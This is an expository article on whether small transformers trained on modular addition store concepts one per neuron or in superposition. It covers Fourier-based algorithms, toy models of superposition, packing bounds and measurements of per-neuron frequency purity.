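# Superposition and the one-feature-per-concept hypothesis in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks

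## The task, the network and the two hypotheses

Superposition and the one-feature-per-concept hypothesis are two accounts of how a neural network stores what it has learned. Under the one-feature-per-concept hypothesis, each internal unit represents a single concept, so a person can find out what the network represents by inspecting the units one at a time. If the network uses superposition instead, several concepts share the same units, and later layers have to separate them. How networks store what they learn is a question in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms people can follow.

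The two hypotheses are hard to test in most networks because nobody knows the full list of concepts. Small networks that learn addition modulo a prime number are an exception, because researchers can write down almost exactly what they compute. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the superposition hypothesis its present form. A few months later, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) described in full how a small network does modular addition.

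### A one-layer transformer that adds

The sum of two numbers modulo p is the remainder when their ordinary sum is divided by p, so 3 + 4 modulo 5 is 2. The possible inputs and answers are the residues 0, 1, ..., p−1. The network receives a pair (a, b) and has to pick the correct residue c. Because only p² pairs exist, a researcher can hold some out of training and later test the network on every held-out pair to check whether it has learned addition or only the training examples.

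Nanda and colleagues chose p = 113, which gives 12,769 pairs, and trained on 30 per cent of them. Their network is a one-layer transformer that reads three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and produces its answer at the equals sign.

The *embedding* is a lookup table that assigns a vector, here 128 numbers, to each residue. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them. Each token position then has a running vector of the same width, called the *residual stream*, which every later component reads from and adds its output to. The first of these components is attention, which has four parallel heads in this network and carries information about a and b to the equals sign.

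The next component is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has 512 *neurons*. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers in the residual stream and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. A neuron's output on a particular input is its *activation*, and the 512 activations for one pair (a, b) form a vector. A final matrix converts this vector into 113 scores, the logits, one for each candidate answer. The network's answer is the candidate with the highest logit.

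A *direction* is a list of weights, one for each coordinate of the activation vector. The sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, measures how far the vector extends along that direction. A direction can therefore represent a property of the input even when no single coordinate does. A neuron is the special case in which only one coordinate has nonzero weight.

Elhage and colleagues explain when individual coordinates are worth studying. If we apply any invertible linear transformation to the residual stream and undo it in the weights that read from the stream, the network still computes the same function, so no particular set of coordinates for the stream is special. In the MLP, the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which does make individual neurons special. This makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it.

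Networks like this one often show grokking, in which accuracy on unseen examples jumps long after the network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this in *Grokking*. In the p = 113 network, the jump came after about 10,000 passes through the data. Nanda and colleagues traced it to a general algorithm that had grown gradually in the weights, and to weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which then removed the memorized answers.

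### Residues on circles

The algorithm places the residues evenly around a circle. For p = 5, the residues 0 to 4 are 72 degrees apart, and residue a has coordinates cos(2πa/5) and sin(2πa/5). As a runs from 0 to 4, the cosine takes the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, which make one full wave, of frequency k = 1. Frequency k = 2 doubles every angle, so consecutive residues are 144 degrees apart. They occupy the same five points, but their order around the circle is 0, 3, 1, 4, 2. Frequencies 3 and 4 are mirror images of 2 and 1.

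An odd prime p therefore has (p−1)/2 distinct frequencies, which is two for p = 5 and 56 for p = 113. Each frequency has its own circle, in a plane whose axes are the cosine and sine of that frequency. Any function of the residues is a constant plus a weighted sum of these cosines and sines, and the discrete Fourier transform computes the weights.

On a circle, addition becomes rotation. With p = 5 and k = 1, residue 3 sits at 216 degrees and residue 4 at 288 degrees. The angles add up to 504 degrees, or 144 after a full turn, and 144 degrees is where residue 2 sits. The network has no access to angles as such, only to cosines and sines, so it has to go through the addition formulas. Write w for 2πk/p. Then

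cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Nanda and colleagues found that their network relies on these identities, in a procedure that they named Fourier multiplication. The embedding supplies the cosines and sines of a and b. Attention and the MLP form the products on the right-hand side. The final matrix then compares the result with every candidate c through a third identity:

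cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

This last step doesn't need to multiply inputs again, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the matrix can store as weights. The left-hand side reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c is the right answer.

The p = 113 network uses five of the 56 available frequencies: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These are its key frequencies. The score of candidate c is approximately a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) over these five values of k.

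One frequency would be enough in principle, since the right answer always scores highest, but the margin can be very small. At frequency 14, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. Frequency 35 gives the same candidate −0.990, so its total over the two waves is close to zero, while the right answer's is 2. A candidate that is off by 16 still scores high on both waves, with 0.994 and 0.961, but frequency 52 gives it a clearly negative value. With five waves, no wrong candidate scores close to the right answer.

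McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, turned this observation into a bound. Draw m frequencies at random and add their cosines with equal weight. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For p = 113, four frequencies are needed for an even chance (ρ = 1/2) of a margin of one tenth of the maximum score (δ = 0.1). Training produces about that many. When Nanda and colleagues repeated their experiment from four other random starting points, each network learned three or four key frequencies, with different values of k every time. The bound grows with the logarithm of p, and McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies in their trained networks also closely follows a logarithmic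 curve.

Measurements support the trigonometric account of the p = 113 network. The five-term sum explains 95 per cent of the variance of the logits over all combinations of a, b and c. The matrix that maps neuron activations to logits responds almost exclusively to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Nanda and colleagues found that keeping only those ten directions halved the loss on unseen pairs. Removing only those ten made the network do worse than uniform guessing.

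Multiplication is the least obvious step, because network layers mostly add. Attention provides one way to multiply. At the equals sign, each head divides its attention between a and b, and the share that goes to a is approximately one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b, at a single frequency. The head multiplies these shares by what it reads from a and b, which also consists of waves, and this gives the products of waves that the addition formulas require. Two of the four heads work this way, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The waves in the other two cancel, so this pair only amplifies the embeddings. The ReLU neurons therefore appear to compute the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42.

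Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the clock and described a variant, the pizza, in a network (p = 59) whose attention they had fixed to a constant. The embeddings still lie on circles, but the network averages the two points instead of adding their angles as the clock does. The midpoint lies on the line through the centre at angle w(a+b)/2, at a distance of |cos(w(a−b)/2)| from the centre. The network then doubles the angle using absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score of candidate c becomes |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the clock's score times a factor that almost vanishes when a and b sit on opposite sides of the circle. Using several circles compensates for this weakness. The pizza network got 32.8 per cent of pairs right when Zhong and colleagues left it only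 one circle, and 91.4 per cent when they left it three. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two algorithms. They re-examined networks of both types, including a clock model and a pizza model that Zhong and colleagues had released, and found the same flat disc of midpoints in the input to the ReLU neurons of each. Both groups accept that these networks embed residues on circles, one for each frequency, but they disagree about what happens after the embedding.

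### How far the Fourier structure extends

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have replicated the Fourier structure in many other networks. McCracken and colleagues found it in MLPs and transformers of one to four layers, for prime and composite moduli. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, found it in recurrent networks, which process their input step by step. Networks can also learn it without grokking. In the experiments in *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), both networks that grokked and networks that improved steadily learned Fourier waves. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a two-layer network with p = 23 on the complete addition table and could fit each neuron's weights with a cosine of a single frequency. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026)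 reports the same pattern for a generalized version of the task. The trigonometric account is now standard enough that *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) judges networks trained with different learning rules (p = 31) against it.

Multiplication modulo a prime can be turned into addition, because every nonzero residue is a power of one suitably chosen residue, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer that uses this. With the residues in their usual order, its embedding looks like noise, with energy spread evenly over all frequencies. With the residues reordered by exponent, the energy is concentrated in four sharp peaks. The reordering changed only the list of candidate features, not the weights.

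Networks differ in how many frequencies they use. The network of He and colleagues uses all 11 that exist for p = 23, whereas a trainable embedding or extra depth reduces the number to a handful. Among the transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect validation accuracy, 34.31 per cent of those with one layer and around 10 per cent of the deeper ones passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others had embeddings that form lines or curves in three dimensions. The test required the four main components of the embedding to match pure waves almost perfectly, so a component that blends two frequencies would fail it. The figures may therefore understate how many networks compute with waves. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows theoretically that training a network with a single neuron does not have to end in a single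 frequency.

### One concept per unit, or several

Elhage and colleagues write that it would be very convenient if the one-feature-per-concept idea held and individual neurons corresponded to cleanly interpretable features of the input. In an ideal image classifier, one neuron would fire only for the colour red and another only for a dog's snout. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* extends the idea to attention heads, so that each component would correspond to "a single concept". Neither text claims that large networks are like this. Nanda and colleagues found something close to this in the adding network, where the computation was separated by frequency and mostly aligned with individual neurons, and most neurons were well described by one frequency each.

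The hypothesis can also be stated in terms of directions instead of neurons. Many researchers now look for concepts in directions, often with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into a large learned dictionary of directions. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that much of this work assumes in practice that each dictionary entry stands for a simple feature. The essay accepts that networks represent many features as directions, but argues that finding many such features is little evidence for the strong claim about networks as a whole.

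Many neurons in real networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues' superposition hypothesis is that this happens because a network benefits from representing more features than it has neurons. It can do so by storing the features along nearly perpendicular directions. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of the others. This error, called interference, does little harm as long as few features are present at the same time. If the hypothesis is right, polysemantic neurons are unavoidable because the network has fewer neurons than features.

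The two hypotheses are difficult to tell apart in a language model. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to explain the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model, using GPT-4. Short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them. The remaining neurons may mix several concepts, or they may track single concepts that nobody has thought to name. Elhage and colleagues want their definition of a feature to allow for such unnamed concepts. They consider three definitions and tentatively settle on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular, and it also gives no list of features to check a network against.

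For addition modulo p, a researcher can list the candidate concepts before training begins and write down each one as a number for every possible input. The candidates are the residues a and b, the answer a + b, the difference a − b and the (p−1)/2 frequencies. Zhong and colleagues recommend mathematical tasks because the tasks themselves are well understood. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes modular addition as a foundational setup for mechanistic interpretability, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call it a standard testbed.

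Researchers who had built an interactive essay on grokking and worked out how a one-layer MLP adds remarked early on that the generalizing model shows no superposition. They mentioned this in passing, to point out that the construction had been hard to find even without superposition. If the concepts are frequencies, the remark is easy to believe of the p = 113 transformer too, because five circles need ten dimensions and the residual stream has 128. It looks doubtful if the concepts are residues, because the same ten dimensions have to keep 113 residues apart.

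## What superposition is and when it pays

Any number of points fit on a circle, so finding 113 residues there does not show how many of them a network can use. A definition of superposition also has to account for whether the stored features can be read back. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) gives such a definition, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) adopts it.

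The definition starts from d features in a layer with m dimensions. Feature i has a value f_i, which depends on the input, and a direction v_i, which does not. The layer stores the features by adding up their directions, each multiplied by its value:

h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + ... + f_d v_d

A decoder is a function that turns h into an estimate of every feature. Its score on one feature is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the feature)

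Perfect estimates score 1, and a decoder that always guesses the feature's average scores 0. Now fix a tolerance ε. A set of features is in superposition if

1. each feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set, meaning that the two are not perpendicular, and
2. a single decoder scores at least 1 − ε on every feature in the set.

Two features whose directions lie 60 degrees apart in a plane are in superposition in this sense, although a linear map can separate them exactly. Elhage and colleagues use a stricter criterion, the strong form of superposition, which requires the directions to be linearly dependent. This is always the case when features outnumber dimensions, and no linear map can then separate features that vary freely.

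The definition also doesn't specify the kind of decoder, so Prieto and colleagues distinguish linear superposition, where a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant is accurate enough, from non-linear superposition, which needs a more complicated decoder.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

The definition refers to directions, not neurons. Shi and colleagues show why with two features and two neurons. If each feature has its own neuron, the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). For feature values f₁ and f₂, the neurons' activations are now 0.71(f₁ − f₂) and 0.71(f₁ + f₂). Each neuron responds to both features, so both are polysemantic, but the directions are still perpendicular. Adding the two activations and multiplying by 0.71 therefore recovers f₁ with no contribution from f₂.

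Polysemantic neurons can appear even in a network that has a free dimension for every feature. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) described one way this happens. Random starting weights tie several features to the same neuron by chance, and regularization or noise during training preserves the arrangement. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Understanding AI from the Inside* when they caution that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. They add that dictionary-learning methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so success with a sparse autoencoder does not establish that superposition is present.

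### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of strong superposition stores two features in one dimension. The features f₁ and f₂ are independent, each equal to 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, and have opposite directions, so h = f₁ − f₂. Shi and colleagues compare two decoders for this code.

One of them uses ReLU. It estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). If only f₁ is on, h is 1 and the estimates are 1 and 0. If only f₂ is on, h is −1 and they are 0 and 1. If both are off, h is 0 and both estimates are correctly 0. The decoder fails only when both features are on, because h is then 0 again and it reports that both are off. This happens with probability q², so the mean squared error on each feature is q². Dividing by the variance q(1 − q) gives

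R² = 1 − q/(1 − q)

R² is 0 for features that are on 50 per cent of the time, 0.95 for those on 5 per cent of the time, and 0.99 for those on 1 per cent of the time. It approaches 1 as features become rarer.

A linear decoder, by contrast, can reach an R² of at most 1/2 for every q. This maximum is the squared correlation between f₁ and h, which is 1/2 because the two features contribute equally to the variance of h. Rarity doesn't help because a linear decoder cannot map h = −1 and h = 0 to the same estimate of f₁, so it makes an error whenever f₂ is on alone. The ReLU decoder makes an error only when both features are on. A linear probe with R² = 1/2 could therefore be reading a feature that the network stores almost perfectly.

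Sharing the dimension gives a lower total error only when q is small enough. Storing f₁ alone and guessing that f₂ is always off gives a total error of q, against 2q² for the shared code, so sharing is better if q is below 1/2. Guessing the average value q for f₂ instead of 0 reduces the error of storing f₁ alone, and sharing is then better only if q is below 1/3.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues asked whether training finds such codes without help. Their toy model receives d feature values directly, squeezes them into m dimensions and has to return the original list. Each feature x_i is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has a matrix W, whose columns are the directions v_i, and a bias b_i for each feature. It computes h = Wx and then the estimates x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). In other words, it measures how far h extends along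 v_i, adds the bias and applies ReLU. Training minimizes the average of

L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i, the weight that an error on it carries.

When a network has two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, sparsity determines which features it stores and how it arranges them. If the features are always on, the network stores only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80 per cent sparsity it stores four features as two opposite pairs, each pair like the code h = f₁ − f₂, and drops the fifth. At 90 per cent it stores all five, with directions that form a pentagon.

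Elhage and colleagues explain this by comparison with a network that lacks the ReLU. Up to constants, its loss is

Σ I_i (1 − |v_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (v_i · v_j)²

The sum on the left falls when the network represents a feature with a direction of length 1. The sum on the right measures interference and grows with every overlap between feature directions. In this linear network, representing an extra feature never lowers the left sum by more than it raises the right one, so the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest.

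ReLU can reduce the error that interference causes. When only feature i is on, with value 1, the error on another feature j is ReLU(v_i · v_j + b_j)². A negative overlap then adds no error, and a negative bias can cancel a small positive overlap. These reductions are reliable only for inputs with a single active feature, because interference from several active features can add up. Sparsity makes single-feature inputs much more common than inputs with several active features. With five features, two or more are on together in 2.3 per cent of inputs if each is on 5 per cent of the time, and in 81 per cent if each is on half of the time.

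To separate the effects of sparsity and importance, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied how often the features were active from always to once in a hundred inputs, training ten networks per setting. The networks either dropped the second feature, stored it in the opposite direction to the first, or gave it the dimension to itself. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp and close to those calculated from the loss of each arrangement. The geometry may not carry over to larger networks. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of it is specific to the toy model, and Shi and colleagues note that a different loss or feature distribution produces different shapes.

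### How tightly directions can pack

The pentagon shows how features interfere in an arrangement of this kind. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with an overlap (inner product) of 0.31. Directions two places apart are 144 degrees apart, with an overlap of −0.81. If the features are residues, the five directions are also the five positions on the frequency-1 circle for p = 5. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) calculates that if two neighbouring features are both on, a reading along one of them returns 1.31 instead of 1.

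A ReLU decoder can still be exact for single on/off features. If each direction has length 1.20 and each feature has a bias of −0.45, a feature that is on alone decodes to 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. Its two neighbours decode to 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, and the other two are negative before the ReLU, which sets them to 0. Trained pentagons use a milder version of this, with a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions. The decoder fails when two features that are two places apart are on together. Their sum points in the direction of the feature between them, so the decoder gives a weak positive value for that feature and 0 for both active ones. If all five features are on, the directions cancel and h is 0, the same as when all five are off, so no decoder can distinguish these two inputs.

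No other arrangement of five unit directions in a plane has less overlap in total. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the sum of (v_i · v_j)² over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j is at least

d(d − m)/m

Shi and colleagues derive the bound from the matrix of all inner products, WᵀW. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to d, and at most m of them are nonzero. The sum of all squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest, at d²/m, when the m eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting the d diagonal entries leaves a minimum total squared overlap of d(d − m)/m. For five directions in a plane, this is 5 · 3/2 = 7.5. The pentagon reaches this minimum exactly, since each of its five directions has a total squared overlap of 2 · 0.31² + 2 · 0.81² = 1.5 with the other four.

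The *capacity* of a feature measures its share of the available dimensions:

C_i = |v_i|⁴ / Σ_j (v_i · v_j)²

The sum includes j = i, so a direction perpendicular to all the others has capacity 1. Each member of an opposite pair has capacity 1/2, each corner of a triangle 2/3, and each corner of the pentagon 2/5. The capacities of a layer's features add up to at most m. For these symmetric arrangements, the capacity is also the best average R² that a linear decoder can reach on uncorrelated features of equal variance, which is why the opposite pair stopped at 1/2.

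Capacity describes only the geometry. To count the features that a decoder can actually read, Shi and colleagues define the *packing degree* as the size of the largest set of features that meets both conditions for superposition, divided by m. A packing degree above 1 means strong superposition. When features are rare enough, the packing degree is 2 for the opposite pair and 2.5 for the pentagon. With linear decoders and a tolerance below 1/2, it drops to 0 for the opposite pair, even though the network's weights are the same. A claim about how many features are in superposition is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the decoder.

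### Why a network would compress

The argument that trained networks should use superposition needs several premises, and the toy model builds all of them in.

Superposition helps only when there are more useful features than dimensions. This is plausible for language, since a text can mention far more people, places and topics than a layer has dimensions, but nobody has a list of these features to count. We can count them for addition modulo 113, where the 56 frequencies each have a cosine and a sine, making 112 features. All of them would have fitted into the 128 dimensions of the p = 113 transformer's residual stream without overlap, and the network used only five of the frequencies.

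The features must also rarely be active together. When the directions are known and k of the d features are active at once, the number of dimensions needed depends on how the features are recovered. An optimization procedure from compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that recovers sparse signals from few measurements, needs a number proportional to k log(d/k). A single linear map that has to work for every combination of k features needs nearly k², up to logarithmic factors. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that about k log d dimensions suffice for a linear readout if the directions are random and the map only has to succeed with high probability on any given input. In each case the required dimension depends only logarithmically on the total number of features, so a very large number of features can fit in relatively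 few dimensions as long as k is small. If most features are active on most inputs, k is close to d and superposition no longer reduces the number of dimensions needed.

Finally, the layers that read the features need a nonlinearity that can suppress interference. Without one, the toy model never stores more features than it has dimensions. The modular network has a nonlinearity in its MLP but none in its final matrix, so any wave the logits depend on must be linearly readable when it reaches that matrix.

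Scherlis and colleagues, whose 2022 results Shi and colleagues review, replaced "rarely active" with a more exact condition. They studied a toy model with a quadratic loss and independent features centred on zero. Their condition uses a feature's kurtosis, which is the average of f⁴ divided by the square of the average of f², where f is the feature's value. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and higher for a feature that is usually near its average but occasionally far from it. Features of intermediate importance can share dimensions when their kurtosis is above 3, but in the cases the researchers analysed, a feature with kurtosis below 3 gets a whole dimension or nothing.

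### Features that occur together

The toy model mostly uses independent features, but many features in real data occur together, so Elhage and colleagues also tested some simple cases of dependent features. When two features always occurred together, the network gave them perpendicular directions if there was room and neighbouring directions if there was not. With still less room, it kept only a combination of the two features. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions, where their interference is negative and ReLU removes it.

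To study correlations found in text, Prieto and colleagues recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words (excluding common function words) occurred in each passage of a Wikipedia corpus, then trained the toy network to reproduce these lists through a narrow layer. They found that interference can help. "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur in the same passages, so if their directions are close together, the presence of "December" correctly raises the estimate for "Christmas". The network recovered "Beatles" poorly when it was the only word in the input, but the surrounding words improved the estimate in 81 per cent of the test passages that contained it.

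Correlated features give a network a second way to save dimensions, one that doesn't require sparsity. If the features vary together so strongly that their values stay within an m-dimensional subspace, a linear network with m dimensions can reconstruct all of them exactly. This also takes less total weight. When a network relies on ReLU to filter interference, each represented feature needs a direction of length about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about d for d features. Projecting onto the shared subspace needs a total of only m, so weight decay favours projection.

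The experiments fit this account. When twelve artificial features were correlated in a cycle, like the months of the year, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged them in a circle. Networks with six to ten dimensions arranged them in opposite pairs, and networks with twelve gave each feature its own dimension. In the text data, the month names also formed a circle. No two months had perpendicular directions, yet a linear decoder recovered them with R² = 0.98, so they were in linear superposition. Both mechanisms can operate in one network. Using a threshold of 0.5 in a model with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted 522 words in linear superposition, all among the most frequent, and 4,073 in non-linear superposition.

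A circle of months in a language model could therefore be a by-product of compression. The circles in modular addition need a different explanation, because each pair of numbers appears only once in the data, so all pairs of residues occur equally often.

### Fourier features are always on

Take the cosines and sines of the key frequencies as the features. For any residue a and frequency k,

cos²(2πka/p) + sin²(2πka/p) = 1

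Every residue lies at the same distance from the centre of the circle, so when its cosine is small its sine is large, and the circle is active on every input. Each wave is also rarely close to zero on its own. For an odd prime p, the cosine is never exactly zero and the sine is zero only for residue 0. With p = 113, the cosine is within 0.1 of zero for only eight residues. A network with five key frequencies has five active circles on every input, and the same holds for the waves in a + b that it computes later.

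The premise that features are rarely active therefore fails completely. The kurtosis criterion supports the same conclusion. A cosine over all the residues has a kurtosis of 1.5, half the threshold, while an on/off feature that is on 5 per cent of the time has a kurtosis of 18. This is evidence rather than proof, because the criterion assumes independent features and Fourier features are not independent.

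The product of any two different waves averages to zero over all residues, so the waves are uncorrelated, and correlation can't help with compression either. Each wave has variance 1/2. For d such features, Shi and colleagues show that a linear readout from m dimensions leaves a total squared error of at least (d − m)/2. Squeezing the ten waves of five circles into eight dimensions would therefore leave an error of at least 1, as much as deleting one circle. The toy model also deletes dense features that do not fit. A modular network can do the same and still pick out the right answer, since a handful of frequencies is enough.

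All of this removes the incentive for the kind of superposition seen in the toy model. It does not make overlapping circles impossible. Uncorrelated waves can still depend on each other, and here they depend on each other completely, because the residue fixes all of them. Suppose that a network laid the circles of frequencies 1 and 2 on top of each other in one plane, so that residue a had the coordinates

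(cos(2πa/p) + cos(4πa/p), sin(2πa/p) + sin(4πa/p))

For every prime above 3, the p resulting points are all different. A decoder that looked up the point could identify the residue and recover all four waves without error. Both conditions for superposition would then hold, with four features in two dimensions. But the decoder would have to be far more flexible than the toy model's. A ReLU with a negative bias removes small disturbances from features that are off, whereas here no feature is off and the disturbance is as large as the signal. A linear decoder would again reach only R² = 1/2.

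Whether networks overlap their circles therefore has to be measured. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 113 with an embedding of 100 dimensions, slightly too few to hold all 56 circles separately. When they kept only the subspace of the key frequencies, which removed over 90 per cent of the embedding's dimensions, accuracy fell from 100 to 94 per cent. Removing only the key frequencies reduced it to 3 per cent. The network had plenty of unused space, so its circles did not need to overlap.

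Prieto and colleagues describe these waves as *value-coding* features, meaning that the number itself is the information, as with a coordinate on a map. A presence-coding feature, such as "this word is cat", instead records whether something is there. Doubling the "cat" feature can be read as a stronger signal for the same word. But doubling a cosine of 0.4 gives 0.8, which is the cosine of a different angle, and doubling 0.8 gives 1.6, which is not the cosine of any angle. The toy model describes features that switch on with varying strength, so it does not fit value-coding features well.

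They conclude that value-coding features can produce a circle without any superposition. This is true of the list of cosines and sines, but not of presence-coding features such as "the input is 17", whose 113 directions have to overlap. The conclusion also doesn't establish what individual neurons do. Circles in perpendicular planes can still share neurons, as the two features in the rotated code did, so each neuron has to be checked to see whether it responds to one frequency or several.

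## Does each neuron carry one frequency?

To count the frequencies in a neuron, researchers take the Fourier transform of its weights or its activations. The input weights, for example, assign one number to each residue a, and in these numbers frequency k appears as a wave A_k cos(2πka/p + φ_k), where A_k is the amplitude of the wave and φ_k is its phase, the angle at which it starts. Frequency k then accounts for this share of the variance:

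A_k² / (A₁² + A₂² + ... + A_n²), with n = (p−1)/2

The largest of these shares is the neuron's purity. A neuron whose weights form a single wave has a purity of 100 per cent.

### Three places to measure

Purity can be measured on a neuron's pre-activation (the weighted sum that enters the ReLU), on its activation, or on its output weights, which determine how much the activation adds to the score of each candidate c. The same neuron can give different results in these places because ReLU creates new frequencies. It cuts off the negative half of a wave, and what remains is no longer a single wave:

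ReLU(cos t) = 1/π + (1/2) cos t + (2/3π) cos 2t − (2/15π) cos 4t + ...

If a neuron's pre-activation is exactly cos t, 84 per cent of its activation's variance is at the original frequency and 15 per cent is at twice that frequency.

For modular addition, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues define a *simple neuron* as one whose pre-activation is the sum of a wave in input a and a wave in input b, both at the same frequency. They found that this form fits first-layer neurons well in plain MLPs and in transformers with constant or learned attention. For an ideal simple neuron with two equal waves and no bias, about 74 per cent of the activation's variance comes from the original waves in a and b. Waves in a + b and a − b each account for another 11 per cent, and the remaining 4 per cent is mostly waves at twice the frequency.

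Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, on addition modulo 23. Given pictures of the letters for a and b, the model draws the letter for a + b. Four frequencies dominated the MLP layer before its nonlinearity (GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU), but the signal covered a much broader range after it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the layer is preparing the information for drawing the image. Some of the spread would occur anyway, because GeLU creates multiples of the frequencies it receives.

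Measurements of a whole layer can't show whether each neuron carries only one frequency. *Grokking Can Be Steered* adds up the spectra of all neurons, and one of its networks relies on more frequencies than the reference network. That network's neurons could each mix several frequencies, or they could each carry one and together cover more frequencies.

### Counts from trained networks

Nanda and colleagues fitted the activations of each of the 512 neurons in the p = 113 transformer with a degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines of one key frequency. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), such a fit has nine terms, which are the products of 1, cos(wa) or sin(wa) with 1, cos(wb) or sin(wb), where w is again 2πk/p. One frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance for 433 neurons (84.6 per cent). This threshold is stricter than it looks, because the nine terms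 leave out the waves that ReLU creates at twice the frequency, and so even the ideal simple neuron would score only 96 per cent.

Nanda and colleagues sorted the 433 neurons by their best-fitting frequency and found that the output weights of each group contained almost nothing except the cosine and sine of that frequency. When they replaced the activations of all 433 neurons with the fitted polynomials, the loss rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy did not change, so the parts of the activations that the polynomials miss have little effect on the output.

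Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, measured pre-activations and output weights instead. They trained a one-layer transformer with constant attention, the type in which Zhong and colleagues had found the pizza algorithm, on 80 per cent of the pairs for p = 59. The model answered every pair correctly, using frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. For most of its 512 neurons, a single frequency explained over 96 per cent of the variance of the pre-activation, and a single frequency explained over 98 per cent of the variance of the output weights. The two frequencies were almost always the same, so Yip and colleagues could divide the neurons into four clusters by frequency.

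They repeated the training from different random starting points, producing 151 networks. Purity remained high: the largest frequency explained over 90 per cent of the pre-activation variance in most neurons. Input and output frequencies matched less reliably. Excluding neurons whose largest component was the constant, they matched for every neuron in 100 networks and differed for fewer than ten neurons in another 27. In the other 24 networks, at least ten neurons had different main frequencies in their input and output weights. Measuring purity in only one place would miss this mismatch.

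The cleanest result comes from the two-layer network of He and colleagues (p = 23). They report that each of its 512 neurons has a single active frequency in its input and output weights, with similar amplitudes across neurons. This network is simpler than a transformer and was trained on every pair. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* repeats the experiment with 1,024 neurons and 15 residues. Each neuron again ends up with one frequency, and the neurons are divided almost evenly among the available frequencies.

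### Neurons below the threshold

In the p = 113 transformer, 79 neurons (15.4 per cent) did not reach the 85 per cent threshold. Some of them may mix key frequencies, but a neuron can also miss the threshold when its input contains only one frequency. Suppose the pre-activation is cos(wa) + cos(wb) − 1, where the −1 is a bias. This neuron is active on only about one pair in six, and its activation has narrow peaks that a polynomial of degree two fits poorly, so the nine terms explain only about 70 per cent of its variance. The share of neurons below the threshold therefore does not measure how many neurons mix frequencies.

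We also can't tell from the replacement experiment how much these 79 neurons matter, because Nanda and colleagues left them unchanged.

Networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, had less tidy Fourier structure. With a dropout rate of 20 per cent, three of Nanda and colleagues' networks used eight or nine key frequencies each, and the trigonometric formula explained only 71 to 74 per cent of the variance of their logits. Their accuracy was still about 99.6 per cent. These figures are again for whole networks, so they don't show whether individual neurons mixed frequencies.

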